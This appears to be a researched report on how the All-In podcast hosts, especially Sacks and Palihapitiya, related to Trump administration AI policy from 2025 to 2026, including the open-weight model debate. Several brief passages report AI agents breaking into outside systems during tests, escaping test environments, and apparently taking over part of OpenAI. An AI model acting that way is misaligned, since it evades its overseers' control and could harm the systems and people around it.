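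The plan both promotes and restricts exports. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to offer complete packages of chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American "AI alliance". It would also explore ways to verify where advanced chips end up and place new controls on parts for chip-making machines. Washington could impose tariffs on allies that sold rivals what the United States would not. These restrictions are in tension with a decision Trump had made earlier in July, when he cleared Nvidia to sell AI chips to China at an Oval Office meeting with Sacks and Huang, The New York Times reported.

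The plan's section on state regulation is more cautious than Trump's speech at the summit, where he said he wanted one federal standard that "supersedes all states". Under the plan, agencies that fund AI would consider a state's "regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. But the plan also accepts the right of states to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, though it does not define which laws are prudent.

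Under the plan's provisions on "woke AI", the government would buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The executive order on the subject gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance, and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership*. Friedberg asked Sacks on the podcast whether companies could still sell biased models to everyone else. Sacks said they could, but called the order "a little bit of a shot across the bow" of Silicon Valley. The plan makes a political choice of its own, because it would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks.

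The AI Action Plan has more extensive safety measures than the summit's talk of a race would suggest. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes a research programme on interpreting and controlling them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would test the most capable models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan also calls for preparations for AI system failures and a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Its measures on deepfakes concentrate on fake evidence in court and do not include the blockchain signatures proposed at the 2024 fundraiser.

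### What the hosts had said on air

The case for the podcast's influence is strongest for the order on "woke AI". Sacks had been criticising "woke AI" since February 2024, when Google's image generator produced Black, Latino and Native American versions of the Founding Fathers. He told his co-hosts that this order was his favourite of the three "because we spent a couple of years on the show talking about" censorship. But O'Brien and Swenson (2025) reported in *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist* that Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Vance and Republican lawmakers had taken up the complaint too. The Republican platform of July 2024 had also promised to repeal Biden's order and to support AI development rooted in free speech.

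The plan's export programme also matches what Sacks said on *All-In* in May 2025, when he defined winning as "the whole world consolidates around" American AI companies. He was already a White House official by then, so he may only have been explaining a policy under way. Huang had been making the same case to the administration, and much of the technology industry had objected to a rule from the end of Biden's term that restricted chip exports to more than 100 countries.

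Sacks had presented himself on the show as a "techno-realist", somewhere between those who want to speed AI up with minimal rules and those who want to stop it. He said trying to stop technology was "like ordering the tides to stop". The plan fits that description because it cuts regulation but keeps some testing. It also fits Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, which its introduction cites. Vance warned against excessive regulation and ideological bias, and wanted American AI to become the world's standard.

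Skilled immigration is the only one of these four subjects that the plan leaves out, and the only one on which a host had obtained a personal promise from Trump. Calacanis won that promise, on green cards, in 2024, but the plan has nothing on visas for AI researchers. When he raised recruitment from abroad at the summit, Kratsios said the country should attract the best scientists, but spent most of his answer on training American electricians and heating technicians.

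Even a close resemblance does not show authorship. Sacks could put his views into the plan through his job, whether or not he had first aired them on a podcast. Companies also had a direct route. In its response to the consultation, published in March 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI rules. No evidence has come to light that the show itself mattered, such as a draft that changed after an episode or an official who recalled taking an idea from one.

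### An industry wish list?

The day before the summit, 95 groups, including labour unions, parents' organisations and privacy advocates, signed a resolution calling for a "People's AI Action Plan" instead of the government's. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that helped to lead the effort, had not seen the final text of the official plan but expected it to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". When people asked about jobs, air, water or children, she said, the government would answer, "But what about China?" *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reports that critics said much the same after reading the plan.

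They had good grounds on the first two pillars. The industry wanted the plan's faster permits, fewer federal rules and pressure on state regulation. Su called the plan "an excellent blueprint" at the summit, and AMD had much to gain from it. The environmental harm is also real. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that week that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes, and asked technology companies to run theirs entirely on renewable power by 2030. The plan sets no such goal.

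Parts of the plan do not fit the description "wish list." It proposes that the government track chips after sale, which chipmakers are unlikely to have requested. It would also require every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, to guard against someone using AI to design a dangerous pathogen and then having it made. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises.

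AI developers face no comparable duty. The government would test their models "in partnership" with them, and the plan does not say what happens if a company refuses or a model fails. This is the main weakness in the plan's safeguards. Supporters can fairly reply that the tests would at least give the government the expertise it needs to regulate later, and that the plan could not create a licensing system because it was limited to what the executive branch can do alone. The administration could have asked Congress for such a system but did not want one.

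### From the plan to the order on state laws

The voluntary review framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 built on the idea of testing models in partnership with their developers. The state-law provision was more contentious, and the dispute began before the plan. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, three weeks before the summit. That vote helps explain the plan's cautious wording. The administration could not override state laws without Congress, so it turned to federal money and federal agencies. Trump admitted in his speech that people had warned him a single federal standard was unpopular.

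The podcast continued to discuss state AI regulation. The full title of All-In Podcast's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, an episode from the autumn of 2025, ends with "State AI Regulation Frenzy". In December, Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws that Sacks had helped to write. The order kept both of the plan's methods, threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money and asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules. It also added litigation, to be run by a Justice Department task force, while the Commerce Department identified the state laws it considered onerous.

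The order also asked for a proposal that Congress could pass, which would exempt state laws on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Trump's policy framework followed in March 2026, and by September the argument had become part of the midterm elections through the campaign operation that Sacks had endorsed.

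## What Palihapitiya has asked of the administration, and his standing with it

Palihapitiya has access to the Trump administration but no known job in it. His co-hosts Sacks and Friedberg sit on the president's science council. In March 2026, Trump also chose Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle for the council, but not Elon Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026). Palihapitiya did not get a seat either. That September, Basu described the podcast's connections to the White House and mentioned Palihapitiya only as a possible candidate for a different post.

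Neither of his last two annual letters mentions a government contract. This is weak evidence that he has none, because the letters are not meant to list his companies' customers.

### Invitations to the White House

Trump held a dinner for technology leaders at the White House on 4 September 2025. *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump’s high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025) lists among the guests Palihapitiya, his wife Nathalie Dompé and Sunny Madra, the president of Groq, a chipmaker in which Palihapitiya had invested. Several guests promised at the dinner to spend money in the United States, including Mark Zuckerberg, who said Meta would spend $600 billion through 2028. Smith records no remarks by Palihapitiya.

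Palihapitiya has also toured the West Wing. According to Tubegraph, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of videos, Sacks's chief of staff escorted the visitors and took them through parts of the president's residence normally closed to guests. If the summary is accurate, Palihapitiya owed at least some of his access to Sacks. He was also at the July 2025 summit when Trump signed the three AI orders. There was no ceremony for the June 2026 order.

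None of this shows that officials took his advice. In June 2026, an Axios reporter who had covered him for nearly 15 years wrote that his opinions "carry weight in The White House". The reporter was introducing an interview and did not name any decision that Palihapitiya had affected. *Chamath Palihapitiya* (Constantin, 2026) uses almost the same words to summarise that interview, so the two articles count as one source.

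Brad Gerstner, an investor and regular guest host of the podcast, has a better-documented effect on policy than Palihapitiya. He helped conceive Trump Accounts, the administration's savings accounts for children, and then promoted them. Basu does not credit Palihapitiya with any comparable idea.

### What AI policy could do for his investments

Groq has been Palihapitiya's most valuable AI investment. The company makes chips for inference, the work of running a trained model to answer requests. Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Looks Set To Make A Windfall* (2025) reports that Social Capital invested $10 million in 2017 and $52.3 million a year later, which gave it close to a third of the company. A copy of the article on Webull, a share-trading platform, adds that he left Groq's board in 2021 and that later funding rounds diluted the stake. The stake's current size is not public.

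In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff, including Madra. Groq remained a separate company, and no shares changed hands. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that most shareholders would still receive payments based on the $20 billion valuation: about 85 per cent immediately, 10 per cent in the middle of 2026 and the rest at the end of the year. On those terms, a 1 per cent stake in Groq would bring in roughly $200 million.

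Government policy affected this investment in several ways. Axios noted that large AI companies had made a series of deals like Nvidia's with Groq, apparently to avoid trouble with competition law, so Groq's investors had reason to want regulators to allow them. Groq also had a joint venture with Aramco Digital to build a large computing centre in the Middle East, which gave it an interest in the rules on chip exports. And it ran Meta's open-weight Llama models. Companies that sell computing power gain when customers can download a model and choose where to run it. But shareholders were due to receive about 95 per cent of the Nvidia money by the middle of 2026, so Groq gave Palihapitiya less reason to campaign for open models that summer than it would have a year earlier.

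His software company, 8090, probably gave him more. He announced it in January 2024, promising to rebuild business software with 80 per cent of the features for 90 per cent less. Its main product, Software Factory, came out in February 2026. It uses language models to produce software for companies, so cheaper models would lower 8090's costs.

Palihapitiya also launched American Exceptionalism Acquisition Corp. A in September 2025, a blank-check company that raised $345 million to buy a business in energy, AI, decentralised finance or defence. Faster permits for power plants or more military spending on AI could raise the value of almost anything it bought. In the June 2026 Axios interview, he called the incentives in his earlier blank-check companies "grossly misaligned".

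In Social Capital's 2026 letter, Palihapitiya says he arranged his portfolio in 2025 "to thrive through the changes that were coming with the Trump Doctrine". By this he meant that America would use tariffs and subsidies to bring production home, so that it depends on no other country for what it needs. He expects the lasting profits in AI to come from critical minerals, chemical processing, batteries and the moving parts of robots. Tariffs and subsidies may therefore matter more to him than any rule about AI models.

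### From the "Sputnik moment" to open models

In Social Capital's annual letter, published in June 2025, Palihapitiya argued that China had caught up with the United States in AI models during 2024, and that Chinese developers had made nearly a third of the best language models by the end of that year. He thought America still led in advanced chips, while China led in producing electricity. He argued that the country that combined the two would win, and that American economic and military power depended on the outcome. He called this "America's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into spending heavily on science. He wrote that the country could fall behind, though it had not yet done so.

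Marc Andreessen had already made the Sputnik comparison in January 2025, about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Palihapitiya's letter gave officials very little to act on. It called for a "cohesive national platform" of chips and electricity but proposed no law, budget or regulation, and it took no position on open-weight models. The Action Plan covered chips and electricity a month later, but officials had started work on it well before the letter appeared.

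In the 2026 letter Palihapitiya criticised the AI companies. He described current AI as an extremely advanced form of autocomplete, and said parts of the industry had settled on "doomerism" because it was the best message for raising money. He argued that the result was public distrust, citing an NBC News poll that put AI's net favourability at minus 20 among registered voters, and warned that this distrust would lead to "worse regulations" and help China. He wanted companies to admit what they did not know and to work within regulated industries "rather than flout them".

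He repeated the complaint on *All-In* in June 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models. According to Asianet Newsable, he predicted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would profit from the mistrust because they could offer customers identity checks, monitoring and audit trails. That month he also told Axios that Meta had "completely fumbled" its chance to lead in AI. Constantin's account of the interview links the criticism to open-weight models, which Meta could have championed.

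The argument over open models became urgent in July, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, matched the performance of the best American systems. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Technology leaders responded by publishing rival manifestos.

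Palihapitiya published an essay on Substack that month. He claimed that fear of China was protecting OpenAI and Anthropic from competition, and warned that restricting open-weight models would raise costs for American companies. He wanted the government to leave open models alone, including Chinese ones, which was a more definite request than anything in his letters.

On 30 August he reacted on X to an article by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about AI agents at OpenAI. Patel wrote that three successive "secret AI civilizations" arose over three months and that the last took over part of the company. Palihapitiya called the article "extremely meticulous" but predicted that it would start "Phase2" of a campaign to shut down open source. He expected the campaign's supporters to argue that if companies could not control their closed models, open ones must be worse. The post had 52 likes when 24/7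 Wall St. copied it for *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used* (2026).

### How well the argument holds up

Palihapitiya is probably right about costs. A company that can download a capable model has an alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic, and even companies that never use it benefit from the pressure on prices. A ban would remove that alternative and hurt many businesses, including 8090.

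Lower costs do not address the concern about misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in July that people could use AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The government could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 because Anthropic controlled access to them, but it could not recall an open model such as Kimi K3 from everyone who had downloaded it. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards without its developer knowing.

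The reports about OpenAI's agents concern a company with closed models that failed to control its own systems. They do not show that open models are more dangerous, and they support stricter rules for OpenAI at least as strongly as they support rules for open models. Palihapitiya was right to expect people to conclude from them that open models are more dangerous, but that does not make the concern a pretext, because a developer can monitor and switch off a model it runs itself, while nobody can do that for every downloaded copy.

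His claim about OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to settle. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in July in favour of open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it, and three days later published a position in which it said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026). But it wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A crackdown would serve the security aims Anthropic gave but also protect its business from cheaper imitators, so the policy alone does not show its motive.

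At least one bill did not fit Palihapitiya's account. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi wrote that opponents accused it of "killing open source" even though, in practice, it put no restrictions on open models and imposed expensive requirements on the closed laboratories. Such a law would hurt the companies it was supposed to protect. But Zvi said he had not yet read the bill.

A reader commenting on Palihapitiya's Substack thought it contradictory to describe the AI laboratories both as sellers of a commodity with no future and as powerful enough to capture Washington. That objection is weak, because a company losing its advantage has more reason to ask the government for protection. The reader's better point was that a developer able to copy the best model for 98 per cent less still needs somebody to pay for the original, and Palihapitiya had not explained who would. The reader also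 thought everyone in the dispute was arguing for their own investments, "Chamath very much included".

Palihapitiya's arguments about China are only partly consistent. Someone can regard China as a serious rival and still think a ban on its models would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. His proposed remedy in 2025 was more chips and electricity, which a ban would not provide. By the 2026 letter, he also saw models as a commodity, like electricity, so he cared less about who made them.

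The same letter nevertheless undercuts his case for Chinese open models. In it he says that a country gives up sovereignty to whoever rents it intelligence, and he treats relying on China's AI as such a rental, even though he describes China's models as overwhelmingly open-weight. He could reply that a downloaded model is not really rented, since its maker cannot switch it off, but that would make his warning to other countries much weaker. He also used the fear of falling behind China in that letter as a reason to avoid bad regulation, a few months before he objected to others using it to restrict open models. American open-weight models as good as the Chinese ones would resolve most of this, which may be why Meta's failure annoyed him so much.

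The administration gave its clearest support for open models in the Action Plan, a year before his essay, so the essay cannot have prompted it. There is no documented link between Palihapitiya and any later decision on open models. If officials decided to leave open models alone, lobbying by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta would be a more likely explanation than his posts.

### The All-In Summit and the "AI Force"

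In early September 2026, safety warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, attracted wide attention in Washington. The *All-In* hosts spent much of their next episode arguing that the alarm was an organised "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Huang paused a live interview at the All-In Summit, the podcast's annual conference, to take a call from Trump. The president called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax", and the audience gave him a raucous reception.

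The call suited the hosts' argument, but Trump had reached the conference through Huang, who had his own access to the White House. Asked about the podcast's influence, a White House spokesman, Kush Desai, told Basu that Trump listened to "a variety of subject matter experts". He said the president's open line to technology leaders was a major reason America's lead had widened. His answer confirms that such leaders can reach Trump, but it doesn't show what any of them achieved. His claim that the lead had widened is also doubtful, because a Chinese model had matched the best American ones two months earlier.

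On the weekend of 19 September, Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the military branch he founded in his first term. He accused "Radical Left Democrats" of attacking AI and said the government would "cherish" the technology and use existing criminal law to deal with harms. He also invited people with a "High I.Q." to apply to be the new AI czar. *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* (Curi, 2026) reports that the announcement surprised his advisers.

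Curi's sources expected the czar to be an experienced spokesperson with Silicon Valley connections who could improve AI's public image. Her article in Axios named five people to watch:

- Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office and Andreessen Horowitz's first employee
- Sriram Krishnan, who had carried on Sacks's work in the White House after he left
- Palihapitiya
- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director
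- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a former Uber executive

Palihapitiya was the only one who had not worked for the administration. He fit the job description well because he already defended Trump and AI to a large audience every week. But Curi did not report that Trump had considered him or that he wanted the post. Basu's mention of him two days later referred to Curi's article.

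Curi saw private investments as the main obstacle for candidates from the industry, and thought they might lead Trump to choose an insider. Palihapitiya would have come under the same conflict-of-interest law as Sacks, and his case looked harder. The White House had let Sacks keep some crypto stakes because they were a small part of his wealth. Palihapitiya was running an AI company and looking for a business to buy in industries that the czar's advice could affect.

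Trump seemed to lose interest for a while. *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September it was unclear whether a czar or a task force was still a priority. That day Trump signed an order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also met the heads of the largest AI companies, several of which signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or deadlines. He then told Axios that he would name a czar within days.

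On Sunday 4 October, Trump instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its leader was Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who had chaired the SEC in Trump's first term. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, used the old title for him, but more people now shared the job. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, listed Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as leaders alongside Clayton. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also named Vice President Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

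The force had no budget or legal authority. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it was to handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their test environments, although the government considered the danger a hoax.

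Two of Curi's five candidates, Kupor and Michael, became leaders of the force. Both had worked in Silicon Valley, so a background in the industry did not rule a candidate out. All four leaders were serving officials, as Curi had expected, but there is no report that Trump rejected Palihapitiya because of his investments. News outlets have not reported any comment from Palihapitiya on the czar's post or on Clayton, though he may have discussed both on the podcast.
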